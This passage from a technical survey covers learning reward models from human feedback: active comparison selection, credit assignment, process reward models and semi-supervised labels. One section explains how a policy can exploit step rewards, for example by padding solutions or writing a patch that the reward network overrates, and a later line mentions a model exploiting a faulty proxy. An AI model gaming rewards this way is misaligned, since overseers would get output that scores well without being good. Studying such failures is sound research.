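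In a test with a simulated swimming robot, the method asked for 20 ratings of short clips. The resulting policy fell short of the best return by 2.4 on average, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to learn the reward as a whole. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, and the method took about 40 hours of computing time instead of two or three. On a set of standard robotics tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, the method also learned faster on average, but random selection beat it on a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model learned this way for one environment may not transfer well to another.

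Choosing comparisons is harder when nobody knows what a query will look like until someone carries it out. For example, a person has to try each setting of an assistive robot before comparing it with the last one. At two minutes per trial, 200 comparisons take nearly seven hours. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) therefore also learn to predict how each setting will affect the user. They choose the trial they expect to most reduce uncertainty across a set of other settings that the user might or might not prefer to the current one. With 30 simulated users, this method needed significantly fewer trials than choosing the comparison with the highest expected information.

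Thompson-style rules choose comparisons to find good answers directly. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the model's current posterior and has reviewers compare the best answer under each. As the posterior narrows, reviewers increasingly see two strong answers.

### Estimating uncertainty in a large network

Most of these rules require a range of plausible reward models, but a standard network provides only one. For a network with a million weights, a covariance matrix that records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related has 10¹² entries. Training an ensemble multiplies the compute required. Developers therefore often share one large network among several small output heads, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Dropout, which also takes little extra compute, switches off random parts of the network to produce varied predictions,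 but its uncertainty estimates can be poor.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead restrict the uncertainty to a small number of directions in weight space. They write the network's weights as θ = Az + θ*, where z has only 200 entries, so its covariance has 40,000. Brief training on a small initial dataset provides the starting weights θ*, and A contains the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. An extended Kalman filter, a method used in robotics to track a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the estimate of z after each label without revisiting earlier labels. The designer can then draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full reward model, and use them to compute the expected information gain of any pair.

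The filter predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Expected information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five ways of estimating uncertainty.

However, the policies trained on the resulting reward models were about equally good whichever method estimated the uncertainty. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, no method predicted them well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between annotators. The filter also assumes a single cluster of plausible rewards. Most of these networks had only two layers of 64 units, so it is unclear whether 200 directions would be enough for a reward model built on a large language model.

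### Near-ties or large gaps

Two results from early 2026 give nearly opposite advice. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a fixed pool of pairs and want to predict the better answer in every one. If the estimated reward gap for a pair is 2 ± 1.5, the first answer is almost certainly better and more labels are pointless. If it is 0.2 ± 0.6, the order is still open, although the estimate is more precise. Their practical rule labels the pair with the largest value of

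(margin of error) − |estimated gap|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. A rule that looks only at the margin of error would choose the first.

They prove how many labels this can save in a simple case. Suppose each of d pairs depends on a different feature, and every gap is 1 except one small gap ε. A rule based on the margin of error keeps labelling every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels. The new rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the two rules need about 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also show that, for a related algorithm that plans whole batches, the main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, although the constant grows quickly if some gaps are large.

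They tested the practical rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training only the last layer of a small reward model. Over 50 runs, the model trained on comparisons chosen by this rule predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than models trained using five other rules. It also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

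Labeling the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, ignoring the margin of error, can fail badly. In a synthetic test of the batch-planning algorithm, 40 of the 100 pairs were close, and those 40 all differed along the same direction. This rule used its labels on those 40, which gave little information about the other directions, and it settled far fewer pairs than any other method.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers with large gaps in quality worked better. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote answers, a reward model with an ensemble of heads estimated their quality, and a selection rule picked two for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then used each rule's dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They proposed two rules: double reversed Thompson sampling, which pairs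 the best answer under one sampled reward function with the worst under another, and DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the largest plausible quality gap.

The table gives improvements over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average across four policy benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark.

| How the rule forms a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
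| Two random answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's answer and a small one's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more, about 40,000 chosen pairs, to match the full dataset without active selection. More than half of reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random pairs came from one policy benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The rules also reduce labeling rather than computation, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

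The two results disagree mainly because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun count a wrong prediction on a near-tie as heavily as any other wrong prediction. When the reward gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,500 labels to establish which answer is better at the usual 95% confidence, but a policy that picks the worse answer loses only 0.1 in reward. A designer who wants a good policy therefore usually doesn't need to find out which is better.

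DPO also trains directly on the pairs selected for labelling. If the reward gap between two answers is 0.2, about 45% of labels favour the worse answer, compared with 5% if the gap is 3, and these labels push the policy the wrong way. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong answers, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from.

The Qwen pairs suggest that the label itself matters little for this purpose. Nobody judged the answers, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, yet these pairs produced the best policy in the table. But the reward model trained on them was much worse than one trained on random pairs. It may have learned to recognise the larger model's writing, a danger that Pukdee and colleagues identified when one source writes all the winning answers. The Qwen pairs also did much worse with two alternatives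 to DPO.

The difference in goals does not explain everything, since DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. DeltaUCB's pool contained answers of very uneven quality, and a reward model can score well on a benchmark without ordering every close pair correctly. Neither study tested its rule against the other's.

### When random selection does as well

Active selection helps less when the candidates are already suitable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the current policy writes the answers and trains on fresh comparisons of them. The paper's active rule chose the prompts where the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest reward gap implied by the policy. The experiments tested this rule with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using labels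 from several reward models and versions of GPT-5.

The active rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random selection to work. Active selection helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in harmlessness training. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, while accuracy hardly changed with active selection. The study tested only one active rule, so it is weak evidence against the others.

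Random pairs also work well for training reward models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the reward model's score by only 0.019 more than random selection did, just below the paper's threshold for a significant difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* suggests that variety matters more than large gaps for this task.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger reduction in labels. Their method at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched conventional training on 200,000. A larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, simulated the reviewers. The method uses an ensemble of heads to decide which answers to compare, but it also updates the policy and the reward model after every 64 prompts and adds a small constant to the training signal to prevent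 a late collapse. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. The tenfold reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of these differences. The researchers also predict a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, an extrapolation well beyond their data.

Whether selection is worth the extra computing depends on the price of a label. Using twenty times the computing isn't worthwhile when an AI judge answers for a fraction of a cent, but it could be when each label takes an expert's afternoon, provided that selection reduces the number of labels needed. Most of these experiments provide little evidence about expert labels because they used simulated reviewers, which can compare nearly identical legal memos all day without the boredom an expert might feel.

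### What selection does to later estimates

Labels chosen in light of earlier labels can't be treated as a random sample. Suppose a designer keeps buying labels for one pair of patches until one patch leads by two votes. If the patches are equally good, labeling stops after two votes half the time, with a score of 2–0, and after four votes a quarter of the time, with a score of 3–1. On average, the apparent winner has 85% of the votes, even though each vote had a 50% chance of going to either patch.

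The usual confidence intervals for a reward model's weights have the same problem, because they assume that the choice of pairs did not depend on the answers. Zhao and Jun's batch-planning algorithm deals with this by collecting a fresh label for every pair it has queried and fitting the final reward model only to the new labels, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed. The practical versions in their experiments skip this step and so lose the guarantee. According to Liu and colleagues, valid inference is still largely an open problem when comparisons are chosen adaptively and reviewers differ.

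The choice of pairs can also change what the reward model converges to. Where the Bradley–Terry model is only approximate, a rule that favors near-ties and one that favors large gaps can produce different rewards even with unlimited labels, because the fit depends on how often each pair appears. Accuracy measured on the chosen pairs is also misleading, since it will look too low if most are near-ties and too high if most are easy. Setting aside a random sample of pairs for testing avoids this measurement problem.

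Tests of selection rules often have a related flaw because they replay old data. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) describes an experiment that draws a request from a fixed dataset and uses the rule to pick two language models to compare on it. If the dataset doesn't contain that comparison, the experiment discards the request and draws another. The rule can therefore learn only from comparisons already in the dataset, and the requests it learns from are no longer a random sample.

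## Estimating step rewards from one late outcome

A label for a whole attempt covers every step the assistant took. Suppose the coding assistant takes 40 steps to open files, reproduce a bug, edit three functions and run some tests, and the patch then fails the end-to-end test. Perhaps one edit was wrong and the other 39 steps were fine. Working out which steps raised or lowered the final reward is called credit assignment.

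A learner that receives only outcomes has to estimate step rewards by comparing attempts. It observes what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that it can therefore detect a mistake only through its effect on outcomes. If reproducing a bug before trying to fix it raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, reliably detecting that effect takes nearly 400 attempts with the step and as many without it. At $500 per test, testing them all costs almost $400,000.

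### Dividing the final score among the steps

Return decomposition looks for step rewards that add up to the final score. In the simplest version, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse, the learner picks the reward function r̂ that minimises

Σ (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²,

where the sum runs over attempts, H is the number of steps and R is the attempt's final score. Suppose attempts score 0.1 on average when the assistant neither reproduces the bug nor runs the tests, 0.5 when it only reproduces the bug, 0.4 when it only runs the tests, and 0.8 when it does both. The fit gives 0.4 to reproducing the bug and 0.3 to running the tests, though nobody scored either step. If every attempt had included both, the data would show only the average total of 0.8, not how much of it either step earned.

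*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network that, after every step, predicts the final score. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.3, stays there when the assistant opens a file, rises to 0.7 when it finds the faulty function, drops to 0.6 after a clumsy edit and reaches 1 after a good one. The step rewards are 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. Together with the initial 0.3 they add up to 1, because each prediction before the last is added once and subtracted once.

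If the step rewards in every attempt sum to the true score, the best policy stays the same, even if the network divides the credit badly. When the predictions are wrong, adding the leftover error to the last reward corrects the total. A good division speeds up learning because the agent no longer has to wait for later rewards to find out whether an action helped. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved scores on Atari games, mostly those with delayed rewards.

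Late states can make it hard to credit the steps that mattered. The finished repository contains the repair, so a network could predict the score from the last state alone and give the edit no credit. RUDDER's network therefore receives the change in state at each step, according to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which still uses the method in its experiments.

### Asking people about each step

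Designers can also pay for labels on individual steps. A process reward model learns from these labels to predict whether each step is correct, while an outcome reward model learns from labels on the final result.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. When a reward model helped choose among 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the process-based model and 14.8% with the outcome-based model.

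The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% from a model trained on step labels. These figures are noisy. The first is 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough. Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model, instead of the answers themselves, lowered the rate to 5.5%. The outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, although Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

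On harder problems, step labels also improved final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to difficult mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

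The two large models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model gave the same solutions both process and outcome labels. Models trained on the process labels did better at every dataset size. The process labels stopped at the first mistake, so they added only the location of that mistake in incorrect solutions. This is good evidence that the location is useful for choosing between solutions. The experiments did not train a policy on the step rewards.

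Results from 2025 are less encouraging. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a process reward model that improved best-of-N selection, but warns that using scores from such models directly as rewards in reinforcement learning tends to fail.

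Step labels also cost more to collect, which complicates comparing them with outcome labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies how much step labels help for a fixed number of examples, and describes a compliance assistant that reasons in 12 legal steps. Labelling every step takes 12 expert judgements per example instead of one, so the same number of examples needs a much larger budget. *The Critical Horizon* also considers labelling only every few steps. As of 2026, the evidence that step labels help is clearer for selecting solutions than for training policies, and many developers train directly on outcomes that a program can check.

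### Step labels from sampled continuations

When a program can check the final answer, it can also help label the steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. A step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does.

If three of the eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375, with a standard error of √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or 0.17. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.76, so the true success rate could be very low or fairly high. If five of eight continuations succeed after the next step, that step appears to have raised the success rate by 0.25, but the standard error of the difference is 0.24. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take nearly 190 continuations at each point.

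The hard label is 1 in this example, but hard labels have their own errors. A correct step in a very hard problem might lead to success in only 5% of continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is then 34%, so the step would get a label of 0 about two times out of three. An incorrect step can get a label of 1 if the model notices the mistake and recovers. These labels therefore measure how promising a position is for one particular model rather than whether the last step was correct.

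The labels were still useful when averaged over about 440,000 solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model on the hard version of the labels, then used it to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it picked a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, step rewards from the process reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%. This is evidence against the claim that step rewards generally fail in reinforcement learning, although the gain over outcome rewards is small.

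The method replaces human work with computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and each needs a cheap check. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a newer approach that generates the continuations with tree search, and says this approach has become the most effective way to make step labels at scale. Neither approach would save money for the coding assistant, where checking each continuation costs $500.

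### How a policy can exploit step rewards

Even when a success rate is a good score for a partial solution, it can be a bad reward for a step. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step example, adapted here to the coding assistant. The assistant first decides whether to rewrite a module or patch it, then whether to work carefully or quickly. A careful rewrite is worth 1, a quick rewrite 0, a careful patch 2/3 and a quick patch 1/2. The continuations come from a model that chooses to rewrite and always works quickly, so the estimated value is 0 after choosing to rewrite and 1/2 after choosing to patch.

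| Plan | True reward | Sum of estimated values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite carefully | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Patch carefully | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the estimated values picks the patch and loses 1/3, because summing those values counts the patch's good prospects twice. An action's advantage is its estimated value minus the value expected before it. Advantages add up to the true reward minus a constant, so a policy trained on them makes the right choice. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds whichever policy supplies the continuations, provided the advantages are accurate. But an advantage is a difference between two estimates, and with eight continuations at each point, most small differences are noise.

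Adding up positive step scores also rewards length. Ten steps that score 0.9 each total 9, while five steps that score 0.95 each total 4.75, so a policy can raise its reward by adding true but useless statements. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank whole solutions, reverses the incentive, giving the long solution 0.35 and the short one 0.77. A policy trained on the product could leave out useful checks, or combine several doubtful inferences into one step if the reward model scores that step higher than the product of the separate scores.

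Automatic labels also teach the process reward model to score a mistake as harmless if the model that writes the continuations usually repairs it. Training then does little to discourage the policy from making that mistake, even if the policy is worse at recovering from it.

RUDDER rewards each step by the change in a single prediction of the final outcome. Like potential-based shaping, this removes the incentive to pad an attempt with extra steps or to repeat progress. The total reward then depends on the final score. If that score is the true outcome for every attempt, the policy can't gain from errors in the step rewards. If it is also a prediction, the policy can still gain by producing a patch that the network scores too highly.

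### When outcomes contain enough information

Whether step labels are worth buying depends partly on how much a learner can infer about step rewards from outcomes. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, the policy that collected the data chose between them at random, and a new policy always takes the first. Each of the new policy's actions appears in about half the attempts, so outcome labels may still provide useful information about it even though its whole sequence appears only about once in a million attempts.

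Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of the individual actions is enough. If the learner fits step rewards to n final scores as described above, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error in estimating a policy's expected return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n).

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the data-collecting policy did, which in the example is 2 rather than a million.

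The main obstacle to such a result is that errors can cancel. The fit might overrate one way of finding the bug by 0.3, underrate the repair that follows by 0.3, and still predict the total correctly. The errors cancel reliably only if the two always occur together. If many attempts reach the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways, a fit that predicts all their totals must value the routes into that state consistently, and likewise the continuations. The proof uses this property at every step to bound the error for the new policy.

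Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in training algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcomes. The theorem only partly supports this. Its bound on the number of attempts grows with H³, which is a million for 100 steps, so step labels could still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance.

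The theorem is weakest for language models that treat each token as an action. The state is the entire text so far, so different token sequences never lead to the same state, and C can be as large as the million in the example. Bounds that rely on C are then as weak for step labels as for outcome labels, so the theorem gives neither kind of label a clear advantage.

### When hidden events make outcomes expensive

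Outcome labels can be far more expensive when success depends on facts that the agent never observes directly. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies an agent that receives a series of early reports, each +1 or −1, and later chooses between two actions. The right action depends on the product of k hidden events, each also +1 or −1. Each event usually matches one particular report (80% of the time if their correlation γ is 0.6), but the agent doesn't know which one. During training, the learner can buy either the verified outcome of an attempt or an audit that reveals one hidden event.

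With two events, the right action depends only on whether they agree. Knowing one of the relevant reports leaves the odds at 50–50, so the learner can't identify the relevant reports one at a time. Only the product of all k relevant reports correlates with the right action, at strength γᵏ. Detecting a correlation of size ρ takes about 1/ρ² observations, so learning from outcomes takes on the order of γ^(−2k) of them. An audited event correlates with its own report at strength γ, so learning from audits takes on the order of γ^(−2) observations. These estimates ignore prices and slower-growing factors.

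For γ = 0.6 and k = 4, the two expressions are about 60 and 2.8. In simulations with 32 reports, the median learner needed 21,176 attempts when learning from outcomes and 598 when learning from audits. Wang set the price of a verified outcome at 1, an audit at 0.1 and an attempt at 0.01, so learning from outcomes cost 87 times as much. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 35, and the prices account for the rest. With γ = 0.8, the cost ratio was about 14.

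With γ = 0.6 and four events, an agent that knows all the relevant reports chooses correctly 56.5% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points better than a random choice. This benefit shrinks as k grows, and Wang's separation applies when the learner has to capture most of it. If a fixed loss is acceptable, a random choice is good enough when k is large enough.

Wang's result is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the extra labels in the two settings contain different information. Jia and colleagues compare the total reward with the rewards of individual steps, which depend on states that the learner observes. In Wang's task, the only reward comes at the end, so labelling every step's reward would just add zeros before the outcome, which wouldn't help the learner. An audit, however, reveals a hidden event that the reports don't fully determine. A step label is therefore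 most valuable when it adds a fact missing from the record of the attempt, such as whether a service the patch relies on was running.

A product of signs is an especially hard case, however. Learning is easier when a patch works only if two independent conditions both hold, because each condition on its own correlates with success, so the learner can learn something about each from outcomes.

Wang also tested neural networks in a simulated corridor. The agent saw the reports at the start, walked on without further information about them, and chose a direction at a fork. One learner observed outcomes for 10% of its attempts and audits for 25%, and used the audits to train its memory. The other learners used the same observation budget on outcomes alone. With one event, both approaches worked. With two and three events and γ = 0.8, every outcome-only learner ended 0.32 and 0.26 below the best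 possible success rate, respectively, the same as an agent that ignores the reports. Observing the outcome of every attempt, which took about five to six times the budget, did not help, and neither did training one of these learners for four times as long. The learner with audits ended within 0.07 of the best rate in both cases.

A control without reinforcement learning gave the same result. Networks trained by ordinary supervised learning on audits solved all ten versions of both the two-event and three-event corridors, while networks trained on outcomes solved none, so the difference came from the labels. With audits, a small language model that read the reports as text solved eight of ten versions of each corridor. Without them, it solved two of the two-event versions and none of the three-event versions.

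Audits reveal the events but not which action is right for a given product, so the learner also needs at least one verified outcome. In a separate experiment, Wang used occasional verification to stop a language model from exploiting a faulty proxy. Audits helped less with exploration. When the agent had to walk around a room to find the reports, the learner with audits solved five of ten versions of each of two tasks, while its closest outcome-only competitor solved two of one and six of the other.

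## Learning from experience without reward labels

Audits and step labels add information about attempts that someone has already examined. Most of a coding assistant's attempts never get a label, but their records still show what the assistant did and how the software responded.

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano called learning from both labelled and unlabelled episodes semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent earns a reward in every episode but sees it only in the labelled ones. The goal is a high reward in every episode, including the unlabelled ones. The labelled episodes may be chosen at random, or the agent may request labels, as in active reinforcement learning.

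Episodes without reward labels are useful because they show how the environment works. An assistant can learn from them that restarting a database takes ten minutes, or that a certain edit breaks the build, even if nobody scored the final patch. But to learn which outcomes to pursue, it needs a substitute for the missing rewards, and every substitute introduces bias.

### Predicting the missing rewards

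A designer can replace the missing rewards with a reward model's predictions, for example by training the model on 500 tested patches and using it to score 99,500 others. The bias then comes from the model's errors on the unlabelled episodes. These errors can be large because people often label successful behaviour first, which leaves the model with few examples of failure.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tested this approach on a simulated robot arm. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without letting it act. The researchers had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks, such as stacking a toy banana, and labelled every time step in only 16 to 47 successful ones. A reward model trained only on the labelled episodes was unreliable. Policies trained with it sometimes did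 worse than behavioural cloning, which imitates the actions in successful episodes.

The researchers then added unlabelled episodes to the reward model's training data and gave every step in them a reward of zero. This labelling is crude, but it supplied many examples of ordinary behaviour, and the resulting policies scored nearly as high as those trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning reached only one to two thirds of that score. With the unlabelled episodes included, labelling eight times as many episodes made almost no difference.

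The choice of training algorithm mattered more. The policies above were trained with critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions and favours those with a high estimated value. Another algorithm, D4PG, did reasonably well on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suspect that imitation protects the policy from errors in the reward. When a policy is trained to imitate, a wrong reward can change which recorded actions it copies but can't easily lead it to actions outside the recordings.

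### Unlabelled data as a mixture

Giving every unlabelled episode a reward of zero mislabels the ones that succeeded. Suppose the designer has a few patches known to work and 10,000 unlabelled ones, of which 30% also work. A classifier trained to separate the two groups gets 3,000 working patches as examples of failure. With so few known successes, a large network can fit this data by memorising them and scoring everything else as a failure.

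Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, correct for this by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture and R the predicted probability of success. The loss for calling an example a failure is −log(1 − R), and its average over the mixture is η times the average over successes plus 1 − η times the average over failures. Rearranging gives

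(1 − η) E_failures[−log(1 − R)] = E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R)] − η E_successes[−log(1 − R)].

The right-hand side can be computed without labelled failures. If the average loss from classifying patches as failures is 0.8 for unlabelled patches and 2 for known successes, then the failures contribute 0.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2 to the unlabelled average.

This correction assumes that the known successes resemble the hidden ones. If every known successful patch is a one-line fix, a successful rewrite in the unlabelled data still looks like a failure. The designer also has to guess η. Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, although about a quarter of their robot episodes were successful, so the method seems to tolerate some error.

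Their agent, ORIL, beat behavioural cloning on all four robot-arm tasks but did not always match training on the true reward. On the sliding task it scored 214, compared with 181 for cloning the successful episodes and 312 for training on the true reward. It was also robust to poor data. When the researchers doubled the dataset for a simulated walking robot by adding low-quality episodes, ORIL's score stayed at about 830, while the score from cloning every episode fell from 396 to 248.

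Konyushkova and colleagues also used the fact that a successful episode usually starts with nothing achieved. They gave each step in such episodes a reward of zero up to a fixed moment and one afterwards. They then split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and had each model relabel the other half, repeating this several times. With 181 to 371 successful episodes per task and no labels on individual steps, this method did about as well as using detailed labels on 16 to 47 episodes.

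### Setting the missing rewards to zero

The designer can also train the policy without a reward model by giving every unlabelled step the same reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the lowest possible reward, which they set to 0 by shifting the scale.

If a fraction f of the records for an action have labels, filling in zeros for the missing labels multiplies that action's average reward by f. When f is the same for every action, all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. When f varies between actions, their ranking can change. Suppose action A has a true reward of 0.6 and labels on half its records, while action B has a true reward of 1 and labels on a tenth. Their apparent rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, so A appears three times as good as B even though it is worse.

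Adding unlabelled data introduces this bias but also provides more information about how the environment behaves. Yu and colleagues show that the error from limited data can grow with the square of a task's length, while the bias from false zeros grows only in proportion to it. The method is therefore better suited to long tasks with plenty of unlabelled data.

The tests on a simulated hopping robot used 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The "reweighted" version keeps only the unlabelled steps with a high estimated value.

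| Labelled behaviour | Unlabelled behaviour | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros, reweighted | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Mediocre | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Mediocre | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |

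Adding unlabelled expert data greatly improved the score even when its rewards were set to zero, because offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which here was good. Adding data with zero rewards lowered the score in two cases. With mediocre labelled data and random unlabelled data, the false zeros caused the drop, since true rewards would have raised the score. With expert labelled data and mediocre unlabelled data, the mediocre data itself was the problem, since the score fell just as much with true rewards.

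Filling in missing rewards with zeros also beat a learned reward model in all four single-task comparisons. In one simulated maze, the score was 82.7 with zeros and 0 with the reward model. Yu and colleagues point out that a reward model sometimes overestimates rewards, and training favours the actions it overrates, whereas zeros can only underestimate. But the labelled data in these comparisons came only from experts, which is a hard test for a reward model. Results also varied a lot between tasks. A simulated arm closed a door 99.3% of the time when trained with the reward model and 12.3% with zeros, although zeros did better on average across the four tasks in that group.

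### Trusting confident predictions

When the feedback consists of comparisons, a designer can use the reward model to label the pairs nobody has judged, then retrain it on these pseudo-labels. Retraining on all of them would teach the model nothing new, so the usual method keeps only those the model predicts with high confidence.

Suppose the model gives patch A a 90% chance of beating patch B. The pseudo-label marks A as the winner, and training on it, with a gradient of size 0.1, makes the model more certain. If A is better, the update may carry over to similar pairs about which the model was unsure. If A is worse, retraining strengthens the mistake. The method therefore helps when confident predictions are mostly right, but it can't reveal the model's confident errors.

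He, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this method SSRM in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They kept pseudo-labels with a predicted probability of at least 80% and repeated the process three times. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons.

| Starting model | Labelled pairs used | Before pseudo-labelling | After three rounds | Trained on all the labels |
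|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | none | 58.0 | 70.1 | not tested |

Llama3-8B closed 88% of the gap to full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels, and Gemma-2B closed 76% with a quarter of them. PairRM was already a reward model, so it needed no further labels to start.

The averages don't show that PairRM's accuracy on RewardBench's hardest chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He et al. explain that the ordinary chat questions tend to favour long answers while the hard ones favour short answers, and that small models struggle to satisfy both preferences. Llama3-8B improved on both kinds of question.

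### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A language model can train on pseudo-labels alone, without any true labels. If it answers a mathematics problem 64 times, the most common answer is often right, so training can reward every attempt that gives that answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning, because the models were trained on the unlabelled questions of the same benchmarks used to test them.

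In early results, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its average over three mathematics benchmarks and a science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The trained model's individual answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it did more than copy its first pseudo-labels. On one benchmark, it did almost as well as a model trained on the true answers.

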